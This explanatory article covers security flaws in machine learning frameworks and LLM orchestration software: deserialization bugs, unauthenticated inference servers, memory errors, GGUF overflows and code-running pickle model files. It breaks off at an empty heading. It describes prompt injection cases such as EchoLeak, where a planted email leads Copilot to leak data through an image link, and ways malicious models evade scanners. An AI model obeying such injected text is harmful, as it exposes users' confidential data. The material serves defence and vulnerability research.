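# Security vulnerabilities in AI and machine learning frameworks and orchestration software

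## The software around a model and how its flaws do harm

An AI system consists of a model and the software that loads it, uses it to answer requests, connects it to data and tools, and passes text between them. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produced. It does nothing until other programs read it into memory and give it input. Like all programs, these contain mistakes, some of which attackers can use to steal data, stop a service or take over a computer. Researchers have reported such flaws in machine learning libraries since 2016. Much of the other software is newer and developed around large language models (LLMs), which read and write text.

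### The path of one request

A claims handler at an insurance company might ask a document assistant what a customer said about some water damage. The assistant answers from the company's letters, contracts and emails, and the question passes through several programs on the way. Each program trusts certain inputs, meaning it acts on them without checking them, and each can reach things an attacker would want. A trust boundary is a line in the system where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and the receiving program should check the data there.

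The handler's browser or office program is the client. It holds the handler's login, so it can reach whatever the handler may read. It treats the answer as safe, so it applies the formatting and may fetch any linked images without asking.

The client sends the question to an application that the insurer's developers built with an orchestration framework, such as LangChain or Langflow. These frameworks chain prompts, models, data sources and code. The application searches the company's documents for relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), then combines them with the question and the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) into one text. To do this, it needs passwords to the document store and the customer database. It treats the documents it finds as safe, and often its own saved data too.

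Attackers can exploit the way a program loads saved data. Programs store objects as bytes and later rebuild them. This rebuilding, called deserialization, is unsafe when the bytes can specify code to run. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. Microsoft describes a flaw in which two LangChain functions failed to neutralize that key in data from users, so the framework could treat the data as a trusted object when loading it. An attacker could use this to extract passwords and other secrets from the program's settings. LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

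A company that uses several models often puts a gateway between its applications and the model providers. The gateway holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM, for example, offers a single address for more than 100 providers and gives each user, team or project a virtual key with its own budget and list of models. According to LiteLLM's *Docker quick start*, its database stores models, keys and spending logs. The gateway accepts requests from anyone with a valid virtual key. Anyone who controls the gateway can spend money on every account behind it and read every prompt that passes through it, including any customer data.

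If the insurer runs its own model, the prompt goes on to an inference server, a program that answers requests over a network. This program controls the GPUs, the expensive processors that run models, and holds both the model's weights and everyone's prompts in memory. The *Security* page for vLLM, a popular inference server, describes traffic between the machines of a cluster as "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate the network. Operators can require a key, but only for addresses that begin with /v1. A stranger who can reach the server can run the model through other addresses, or pause it, without a key. vLLM's developers therefore recommend putting a filtering server in front that lets through only requests to chosen addresses.

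The inference server relies on a framework, a library for building, training and running models, such as PyTorch, to do the arithmetic. PyTorch can spread its work over many machines. For speed, this feature has no authorization, so it accepts connections from anywhere and executes whatever work arrives. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that anybody on the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. Security researchers call this remote code execution (RCE), meaning that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. It is usually the worst thing a flaw can allow, because the attacker gains all the access the program had. The PyTorch developers do not count this behaviour as a vulnerability, because they designed the feature for private networks and leave it to the operator to provide one.

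Weights files are also a security risk. The same policy warns that "Pytorch models are programs", since some file formats can carry code that runs when the framework loads the file.

The model may reply with an answer or with a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a policy or send an email. The model only writes text, so the orchestration software reads the tool's name and parameters from that text, calls the tool with the company's permissions, and adds the result to the prompt. It often calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) express this cycle as a formula in *Bridging AI and Software Security*. A reasoning step r uses the system prompt S, the user's prompt U and the list of tools T to pick a tool F and parameters P. The tool returns an output O = F(P), and a step ρ works that output into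 the final response, R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O). An attacker can target any of the seven quantities S, U, T, F, P, O and R.

O deserves the least trust of these, because outsiders write many of the web pages and emails that tools fetch. Yet most agents (models that use tools over several steps) treat it as authoritative, according to Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this mistake. A single person sorted the survey's papers, so that claim may be too broad, but the cases that follow show the mechanism clearly.

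### Finding, recording and scoring flaws

Auditors read code by hand and also use automated tools. Static analysis searches source code for flaws without running it, for instance by tracing whether text from a web request can reach a command that executes that text. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes and other failures.

A flaw in published software usually gets a CVE, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE, from the Common Weakness Enumeration, identifies the type of weakness. For example, CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in PyTorch that allowed remote code execution (RCE) through a malicious model file. OSV, an open vulnerability database, classifies it as CWE-502, the deserialization of untrusted data (*CVE-2025-32434*, 2025). A security advisory is the published notice that lists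 the vulnerability, the affected versions (here 2.5.1 and earlier) and the fix (2.6.0).

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A later PyTorch flaw, in OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), scores 8.8. The victim has to load a file, but the damage is high in all three categories. A vLLM flaw in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) needs no action by the victim and scores 7.5 because the scorer judged that it damages only availability. The advisory's summary line nevertheless reads "Data exposure", so it helps to read the text as well as the score.

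### Attacks on models, conventional flaws and model-mediated flaws

An attack on a model exploits its learned behaviour and can succeed even when all the software works as its developers intended. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data. For example, if the insurer trains its model further on old claim letters, someone could slip in doctored ones that teach it to call every claim from a certain garage genuine. In a jailbreak, a user, such as a claims handler, finds a phrasing that gets the model to answer a question its makers trained it to refuse.

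NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that such attacks should not get CVEs, because they exploit properties that all models share and no patch removes. The company allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, since those are a distinct object that users can identify and delete. OpenAI (2025) likewise excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy.

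A conventional flaw is a vulnerability that also occurs in programs with no model. Suppose the assistant's upload page saves each file under the name the sender chose. An attacker could choose a name that places the file outside the upload folder and overwrites one of the server's own programs. Security researchers have known about this flaw, called path traversal, for decades, and an attacker can exploit it without the model ever running. Most flaws in AI software are conventional, and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, found no implementation weakness unique to LLMs.

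A model-mediated flaw is a vulnerability that an attacker exploits through the text a model reads or produces. Suppose an outsider sends the insurer a claim letter containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to collect other customers' details. This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. By itself, it changes only what the model writes, and the harm comes when other software acts on that output.

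Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search pulls the email into the prompt. Instructions in the email lead the model to write confidential details into the web address of an image. The client loads the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, with no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent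 Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

To tell a model-mediated flaw from a conventional one, ask whether the exploit needs the model to do anything. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, apply this test to published flaws and describe three ways a model can take part:

- It writes code, a database query or a command that another program executes.
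- It chooses a tool, or the tool's parameters, and so triggers a privileged action.
- It produces output that a program displays or parses unsafely.

Only 41 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities they collected passed the test.

These flaws are less new than the term "prompt injection" suggests. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the catalogue entry for unchecked output from generative AI, warns against using it to classify real vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's editors, many flaws labelled prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection, with the hostile input arriving through the model. Such flaws are easier to fix because, although nobody knows how to make a model immune to hostile prompts, developers can treat its output as untrusted input, as OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises.

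The same target can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack. In an example from Gasmi and colleagues, a bank's system prompt forbids transfers above $10,000. An attacker might bypass the limit by instructing the model to ignore it, or by adding an override field to the transfer tool's parameters. Both attacks would fail if the tool itself checked the amount and accepted no override.

Counts of flaws depend on how the flaws are classified, and vendors differ on which ones receive a CVE. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE although the fault was on its own servers. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVEs for faults on its servers, so a similar flaw in one of its hosted services would probably have no entry. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies flaws differently again, as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI.

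### What an attacker gains

This software is an obvious target for theft because it holds so many credentials and so much data. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a malicious version of the LiteLLM package stole credentials and installed a backdoor. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release on March 30.

Model weights are also worth stealing. An attacker can attack the model itself by trying to reconstruct it from its answers to many queries, but an intruder who can read the weights file can just copy it. Write access lets an intruder replace the file, and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026) connects such tampering with exposed model files and software that never verifies their integrity.

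An attacker can change a model's outputs by editing the system prompt or a stored document, without touching the weights. If a claims handler then reads in the output that a policy excludes flood damage, they have no reason to doubt it. Chu points out that text planted in an agent's long-term memory can alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

An attacker can interrupt service simply by calling vLLM's unprotected pause endpoint. Overuse causes the same harm more slowly, and the owner has to pay for the extra usage.

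Finally, a flaw in AI software can give an attacker access to the wider network. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* describes how one malicious model file, opened by a data scientist, could expose that person's GitHub and cloud credentials, which the attacker could then use to reach the company's data and other models. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this, but the steps are the same as in any intrusion that starts on an employee's machine.

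### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes a widely used list of ten risk categories for applications built on language models. OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024, after brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. OWASP (2026) released a new edition on August 3, 2026. According to its announcement, the project also tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition. The last column below follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

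| 2025 | Category | What it covers | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks of personal, financial or other confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Supply Chain | Compromised third-party models, data and packages | 4 |
| 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training or retrieval data | 5 |
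| 5 | Improper Output Handling | Passing model output to other software unchecked | 10 |
| 6 | Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 3 |
| 7 | System Prompt Leakage | Exposure of the developers' instructions and any secrets in them | 8, as "hidden context exposure" |
| 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer behind RAG | 9 |
| 9 | Misinformation | False output that people rely on | 7 |
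| 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing power and money | 6 |

The list mixes all three kinds of weakness. Poisoning is an attack on a model, improper output handling is model-mediated, and misinformation may involve no attacker. The list gives little space to conventional flaws. A memory error in PyTorch or an inference server without a password fits, at best, under Supply Chain.

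## Memory errors in machine learning libraries, from 2016

In early work on attacks against machine learning, researchers assumed the software was correct and studied how an attacker could fool an algorithm by changing its inputs. For example, an attacker could alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels it. Such a photo is called an adversarial example. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) studied what an attacker could do with bugs in the code.

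Many of those mistakes are memory errors. Machine learning libraries do most of their arithmetic in C and C++, which are fast but leave programmers to manage memory themselves. If a program reserves space for 100 numbers and then writes 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever lies next to that space. The program may crash or continue with damaged data. An attacker who chooses the extra numbers carefully can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code.

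### Steered fuzzing

Stevens and colleagues first listed the parts of a typical machine learning program and what a bug in each could do:

| Component | Its job | What can go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Turns a file into numbers | Missing checks on the file | Wrong output, a crash, or code execution |
| Prediction | Applies the model to those numbers | Values too large or too small to store, invalid values, lost precision | Wrong labels |
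| Cost function and minimization | Measure the model's errors in training and reduce them | The same numerical faults | A badly trained model, or training that never ends |
| Model representation | Stores the trained model | Lost precision | Wrong labels |
| Clustering | Groups similar items | The same numerical faults | Items in the wrong groups |

Outside files enter only through feature extraction, so every outside attack must start there, but the damage can spread. For instance, a faulty calculation may produce NaN ("not a number"), which makes later results NaN too. If the cost function returns NaN for every training example, the training loop can run forever without improving the model.

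To look for such bugs, the researchers used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that changes an input over and over, favours changes that make the program run new code, and reports crashes. A wrong answer is not a crash, though, so AFL would normally ignore it. Their technique, steered fuzzing, gets around this. With OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, it worked as follows:

1. Start with a photo in which OpenCV finds a face.
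2. Wrap the code that reads the image in a handler that catches crashes and exits normally. AFL then ignores crashes in the image reader, which would otherwise swamp the results.
3. After the face detection step, add a check that deliberately crashes the program if it found no face.
4. Let AFL alter the photo until the program crashes.

After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer AFL produced a picture that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV only partly rendered, so OpenCV's detector missed the face. The method succeeded in all five trials.

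The team found seven bugs in all. OpenCV had the faulty drawing and two memory errors. Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by behaviour, had a memory error and a loss of precision. Scikit-learn, a Python library, also had a loss of precision, which the researchers found by reading the source because AFL did not work with Python. The seventh bug was in libarchive, which Malheur used to unpack files and which also came with Linux and OS X. This bug allowed an attacker to run code by supplying a corrupted archive. The libarchive bug and OpenCV's two memory errors received CVEs.

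Stevens and colleagues claim that such bugs enable "strictly more powerful attacks" than adversarial inputs. Their results support part of this. The attack with the altered photo required no knowledge of the trained model and worked on the first attempt. In Malheur, one malicious archive could overwrite the numbers the program had computed from other people's files, whereas an adversarial example at test time changes only its own result. An attacker who can run code can write any result they choose.

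The word "strictly" is too strong, however. The Malheur demonstration ran with address space layout randomization (ASLR) switched off. ASLR is a standard defence that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, and a real attacker would have needed another bug to get around it. The researchers also never managed to use Malheur's loss of precision to change a cluster. Most importantly, these attacks stop working once someone fixes the bug, as happened with libarchive and Malheur in 2016, whereas adversarial examples don't need a bug.

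The maintainers of the affected software took crashes and code execution more seriously than incorrect outputs. None of the bugs that only changed an output got a CVE, and maintainers marked many "WONTFIX". Stevens and colleagues concluded that people misunderstood the threat. But a maintainer could fairly reply that failing to render all of an unusual JPEG is an ordinary bug, and that its danger depends on what others build with the library. Similar disagreements came up later over TensorFlow, PyTorch and llama.cpp.

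### Flaws inherited from other libraries

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, examined three popular frameworks: Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They described a deep learning application as three layers. At the top are the application's own logic and its model, which the developer sees. The framework is in the middle, and under it are the libraries that it uses to read images, process sound or do arithmetic. Developers rarely look at the lower layers, which are large. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, Torch more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. TensorFlow also relied on 97 Python modules, Torch on 48 Lua modules and Caffe on 137 packages, mostly compiled libraries. (The researchers counted these in different ways, so the numbers do not show which framework depended most on outside code.)

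The researchers found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVEs. All 15 were in the bottom layer, in code that the framework developers used but did not write. Eleven of them were in OpenCV.

The researchers describe three outcomes, the mildest of which is that the program hangs or crashes. NumPy, a library that TensorFlow applications commonly use for array arithmetic, has a function that adds padding around an array. When this function received an empty array, a variable in its loop became negative and the loop never ended. A specially made sound file could therefore hang a sample TensorFlow application that classified city noises.

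A memory error could also change a classification. OpenCV's BMP reader calculated where in memory to write the pixels without first checking the image's dimensions, so a malformed image could make it write pixel values elsewhere, potentially over the classification result. Xiao and colleagues present this as a possibility and report no demonstration.

The researchers demonstrated the worst outcome, a takeover of the machine. A BMP file can include a palette, or list of colours. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for it, enough for 256 colours of four bytes each, but read the number of colours from the file. If that number was more than 256, the extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory. With a crafted image, the researchers made one of Caffe's sample programs open a remote shell, a command line on the victim's machine that the attacker controls. If an insurer had used such a program to sort claims,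 a customer could have attacked it by submitting a crafted image as a photo of water damage.

Programs that take pictures straight from a built-in camera are safer, though an attacker might tamper with the sensor or fake its messages to a server. Flaws in image readers can also help attackers poison training data. Xiao and colleagues noticed that frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, so a person checking the training images might not see what the model will learn from.

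Xiao and colleagues also criticize the earlier work by Stevens's team, saying it did not find or release vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers had confirmed. But Stevens and colleagues report that the maintainers had acknowledged three by January 2016. Both teams found serious memory errors in OpenCV's image code, and Xiao's team gave the more complete demonstration.

### Fuzzing the operators

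AFL is a coverage-guided fuzzer, which favors changes to the input that reach new code. This works well on an image reader, which has separate code for different headers, palettes and compression methods, but poorly on the model itself. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit classifier, in which almost every image goes through the same layers and so runs the same code, whether it shows a 3 or an 8. Coverage therefore gives no sign that an input is close to triggering an error that occurs only for certain values, such as a division by zero.

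Later researchers therefore tested a framework's operators one at a time. An operator is a basic calculation, such as multiplying two matrices or averaging patches of an image. A developer calls it from Python, and the framework passes the request to a kernel, a fast routine that usually runs as C++ on the processor or as CUDA code on an NVIDIA GPU. Most inputs are tensors, arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Kernels often rely on a tensor having a sensible shape, and a fuzzer can test what happens when it doesn't.

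*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) automated the whole process. The tool inserts a fuzzing routine into each kernel and then runs the framework developers' own tests. When a test reaches a kernel, the routine calls the kernel repeatedly with unusual inputs of the right type, such as empty lists and tensors with huge values or a dimension of size zero. After a crash, IvySyn generates a short Python program that triggers the same fault through the framework's Python functions, so the developers can reproduce it.

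The researchers compared IvySyn with Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes in about nine hours, while Atheris found 35. When the researchers gave Atheris IvySyn's information about input types, it found 59 but took about 85 hours. IvySyn uses no coverage information. The result fits Xiao and colleagues' observation and suggests that, when fuzzing operators, knowing what a valid input looks like matters more than knowing which lines of code have run.

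Such tools, along with manual audits, produced a surge of reports, mostly about TensorFlow. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts 34 TensorFlow vulnerabilities in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 10, 2023. *ConFL* (2023), which describes a fuzzer that works out the rules for valid inputs, gives a total of 432 and reports that the fuzzer found 84 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Security teams at two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Baidu, reported many of the flaws in TensorFlow's 2021 advisories, and the 360 team was still the main source in TensorFlow's 2023 list. Several Qihoo 360 researchers also co-wrote the 2017 study of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

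These counts are a poor measure of which framework was safer, because security bugs in PyTorch seldom became CVEs. Lai and colleagues found 407 entries for TensorFlow in the official database but only one for PyTorch, although PyTorch had more than half as much C and C++ code. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) found only four PyTorch CVEs, so the researchers searched the project's public bug reports, where they identified 98 security problems.

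Searching bug reports has the opposite weakness, because it can count ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Lai and colleagues searched the code changes of five projects for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation", then sorted the results by hand. They counted 3,049 vulnerabilities, 2,154 of them in TensorFlow. The largest group they describe, with 950 cases, involves poor control of memory and other resources, such as a failure to check a tensor's shape. Another 418 involve faulty calculations. But one of their examples is a change that prevents a division by zero when normalizing data in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from that bug.

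### Which crashes are security flaws?

Many of the TensorFlow CVEs involve checks that developers placed in the code to abort the program if something impossible seems to have happened. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29523* (2021), for example, describes a check that an attacker could trigger for denial of service by passing an invalid shape to one operator. PyTorch does not abort in this way, which may help explain its shorter list of CVEs.

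Christou and colleagues looked more closely at their 135 Python programs that each crashed a framework. Of these, 76 caused an abort or an arithmetic exception, and 28 made the framework follow a null pointer. These faults stop the program but do not let an attacker read or alter its memory. The researchers could not analyse four others, which were in GPU code. The remaining 27, a fifth of the total, involved reads or writes that an attacker might be able to direct. The developers nevertheless fixed 61 of the flaws as security vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVEs, of which 22 were for aborts.

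The risk depends mainly on whether an outsider can choose the operator's inputs. Usually the model's developer chooses the settings, such as how far a filter moves at each step, and a user supplies only a picture or some text. Someone who can call any operator with any settings can already run programs on the machine, so crashing it gains them little. Christou and colleagues reply that some online services pass users' data to the framework. They cite IBM's warning that an attacker could exploit TensorFlow flaws in its Watson Discovery service by sending a specially crafted request.

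TensorFlow's *Using TensorFlow Securely* treats models as programs, as PyTorch's policy does. A memory error in an operator counts as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. Anyone reporting such an error should demonstrate the attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The policy also lists the file formats considered safe to accept from untrusted sources. The list includes BMP but not JPEG, so the policy does not cover flaws in reading JPEGs.

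The stack.watch page *Recent Google Tensorflow Security Vulnerabilities* shows only three CVEs between July 2024 and September 2025. The strict rule may be one reason, but the fuzzers may also have already found the easy bugs, or researchers may have moved on to newer software. PyTorch's policy has caused similar confusion. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) gives a crash in a PyTorch operator a severity of 5.5 but adds that the flaw's "real existence" is in doubt, because the project already warns against running unknown models.

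Waiting for a crash also misses errors that leave the program running. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, looked for these in GPU code. They wrote down the rules that an operator's settings must obey. For a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, the output height is

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

where H_in is the input height, P the padding around the edge, D the spacing between the filter's elements, K the filter's height and S the size of each step. An input 128 pixels high, with K = 5 and the other settings at 1, gives an output of 126. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, picks a valid combination. GPU-Fuzz then rules out the value of one randomly chosen setting and asks the solver for another combination, which gradually pushes it into unusual territory. Each test runs under an NVIDIA tool that reports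 invalid memory accesses.

Li and colleagues found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework. Five of them, all in PyTorch, corrupted GPU memory without an error message. For a hospital that analyses scans, a wrong result with no warning could be worse than a crash. The researchers also point out that GPUs let programs overwrite their own instructions, so an attacker might use such a bug to change what the GPU computes. They do not demonstrate an attack, and under TensorFlow's rule a bug of this kind would need a demonstrated attack to count as a vulnerability.

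### llama.cpp and its model files

llama.cpp is a C and C++ program that runs language models on a user's own computer. It also does the underlying work in popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. Its models come in a format called GGUF, which holds the weights together with a description of them: how many tensors there are, what shape they have, and the model's vocabulary. Users routinely download these files from strangers. The program reads the description first and uses it to decide how much memory to reserve, so a false number in the file can have the same effect as the false palette size in OpenCV.

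In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald found that the program made almost no checks on these numbers. To decide how much memory to reserve, it multiplied the number of records in the file by the size of a record. Computers store such results in a fixed number of digits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a small one. For example, if a counter could hold only the values 0 to 255, six records of 48 bytes would need 288 bytes, but the counter would show 32. The program would reserve 32 bytes and then write 288. Real counters are far bigger, but an attacker can put numbers in a file that are large enough to overflow them. Archibald thought that the overflows would be fairly easy to exploit. Archibald's company, Databricks, reported six bugs on January 23, 2024, and the developers merged fixes within a week. Cisco's security researchers separately found another overflow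 in the same code, which Cisco Talos' *TALOS-2024-1912* rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

The same kind of error recurred in 2025 and 2026. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the main function that reads GGUF files. The developers fixed it in July 2025, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* records that the fix missed some places. An attacker could still write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a similar error in a function that calculates a tensor's size. For certain dimensions, the function could return about 4 megabytes when the true size was in exabytes, or millions of terabytes. The developers have fixed both 2026 flaws, but each fix corrected only particular calculations and left any other unchecked multiplication in place.

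Attackers can exploit llama.cpp through network requests as well as model files. Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) describes a flaw in its built-in server that could make it write outside its memory when one field of a request contained a negative number. According to CVELogic, another flaw, rated 9.8, let anyone who could connect to the feature that spreads a model over several machines read and write the program's memory without a password. The developers fixed it in build b8492. Applications built on this model file format have had related flaws, such as the "Bleeding Llama" bug in Ollama, which *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists as a read beyond the end of memory.

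On January 11, 2026, llama.cpp's developers, like TensorFlow's, limited what they would treat as a vulnerability. The project's security policy covers the code that reads GGUF files but excludes bugs that only crash the server. It also requires a working demonstration and rejects reports written entirely by AI. The volunteers who maintain the project ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. The policy is hard to interpret on untrusted models because it advises users to run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment) but adds that none of the topics in that advice count as vulnerabilities. On a strict reading, this would exclude most malicious GGUF files, yet the developers fixed the overflows of 2026.

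Researchers who disagreed with the maintainers sometimes published their findings elsewhere. In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) described six alleged flaws in the GGUF code the day they were found, without CVEs. Several of the claims involve missing limits on values in the file, and the most serious depends partly on 32-bit systems, which few people use for large models.

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes a longer dispute. Tokarev and Itach, who work at the security company Cyera, reported their first flaw in July 2025. The maintainers closed several of their reports without a fix, and MITRE assigned no CVEs despite months of requests. Another organization, VulnCheck, assigned ten in May 2026. The flaws include overflows like those above and use-after-free errors, in which one part of a program releases memory that another part is still using.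 To find the use-after-free errors, the researchers wrote out the normal sequence of steps, split it between two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) and looked for moments when one thread could release something the other still needed. They say they used such an error to run their own code in an Android example. Against the server, about one attempt in 100 gave them control over an address that the program read, but a full takeover would have needed further steps.

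The severity of individual flaws is debatable. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* treats one of the ten, since fixed, as a minor leak because the attacker must already be able to write files in a particular folder on the machine. Five of the ten were still unpatched on June 1, 2026, including two in the server that are rated 9.2 on the newest version of the CVSS scale. Attackers can trigger those two remotely only if the operator has enabled a feature that unloads the model when the server is idle. Tokarev and Itach have published their own patches for the five, and they advise operators to leave the feature off on any server that accepts requests from people they do not trust.

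## Model files that run code when loaded, from 2021

The flaws in llama.cpp's file reader were mistakes that the developers could fix by checking the numbers in each file. Some other model formats are designed to let a file run code, so a program that reads such a file correctly will also run any code an attacker has put in it.

This matters because most people who use large models download them rather than train their own from scratch, usually from a hub, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

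### How a pickle file works

Most of the danger comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small program, called a virtual machine, carries out one at a time. The machine keeps its working data on a stack, adding and removing items at the top.

The security company Trail of Bits traced a harmless example in *Never a dill moment* (2021). The object is a Python list, [1, '2', {3: 4}], which contains a number, a piece of text and a dictionary that links 3 to 4. When a program saves the list, Python writes instructions for rebuilding it. When another program loads the file, the virtual machine follows them (leaving out some bookkeeping):

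1. Put an empty list on the stack, then a marker.
2. Add the number 1 and the text '2'.
3. Add an empty dictionary, then the numbers 3 and 4.
4. Take off the 4, the 3 and the dictionary, and put back a dictionary that links 3 to 4.
5. Take off everything down to the marker and put it in the list.
6. Stop and return the top item, which is now the complete list.

Nothing here can do any harm, but models also contain more complicated objects, which pickle rebuilds with further instructions. GLOBAL fetches a Python function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it with arguments from the stack. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an object that holds a model's weights. Python saves it as a filename and the name of a function that reads weights from disk, and calls that function when someone loads the pickle file. An attacker can write a file that instead names a function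 for running operating system commands. The command runs during loading, before the model has processed any input. GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because it can import a Python module, which runs code in that module.

Kellas and colleagues note that security researchers have publicized this danger since 2011. Python's documentation also includes a warning never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. Machine learning developers used pickle anyway, since it comes with Python and can save almost any object. PyTorch's standard files, for example, contain pickles.

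In 2021, Trail of Bits applied the old warning about pickle files to shared models. It released Fickling, a tool that works out what a pickle file would do without running it and can also insert code into one. In a simple test, an altered file printed a message and then returned the original list, so a victim might not notice an attack that printed nothing. The company also altered a PyTorch model so that loading it sent the files in the current folder to a remote server.

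### Scanners on model hubs

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with several scanners and shows the results next to each file. One, Picklescan, identifies the functions that a pickle imports and compares them with lists of dangerous and safe ones. Others come from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware.

A scanner can miss an attack if it reads a file differently from the framework that will load it. Some early scanners checked only the first pickle in a file, so attackers put their code in a later one. Developers fixed that, but other gaps remained. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on malicious pickles packed in ways the scanners were not designed to handle, and none could scan any of the pickles.

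Lists of dangerous functions are also incomplete, because many Python packages contain a function that can run code. For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models whose code ran through little-known packages, through an extra file supplied with the model, or through an altered copy of a standard Python module. The open-source versions of Picklescan and ModelScan, a Protect AI tool, caught none of them. Hugging Face's version of Picklescan flagged samples of the first two types. Fickling, which treats anything unfamiliar as suspicious, caught all 3,000 but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, too many false alarms to review.

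Picklescan raised no false alarms in that test, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers had used Hugging Face's scanners to confirm that the harmless models were safe. Qin and colleagues found that Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%). Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the virtual machine's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones, then examines how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but Qin and colleagues had assembled this collection themselves, and nobody had yet designed an attack to evade DITTO.

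Hugging Face's safety labels can be misleading. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded attacks that exploited recently published flaws to the site, with Hugging Face's permission. Two of the attacks used Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share scikit-learn models. The site labelled both files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops. Picklescan used the file's extension to determine what to examine, so it recognized a malicious pickle named .pkl but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when its name ended in .skops. The site also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that attackers sometimes misuse.

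### PyTorch's weights_only setting

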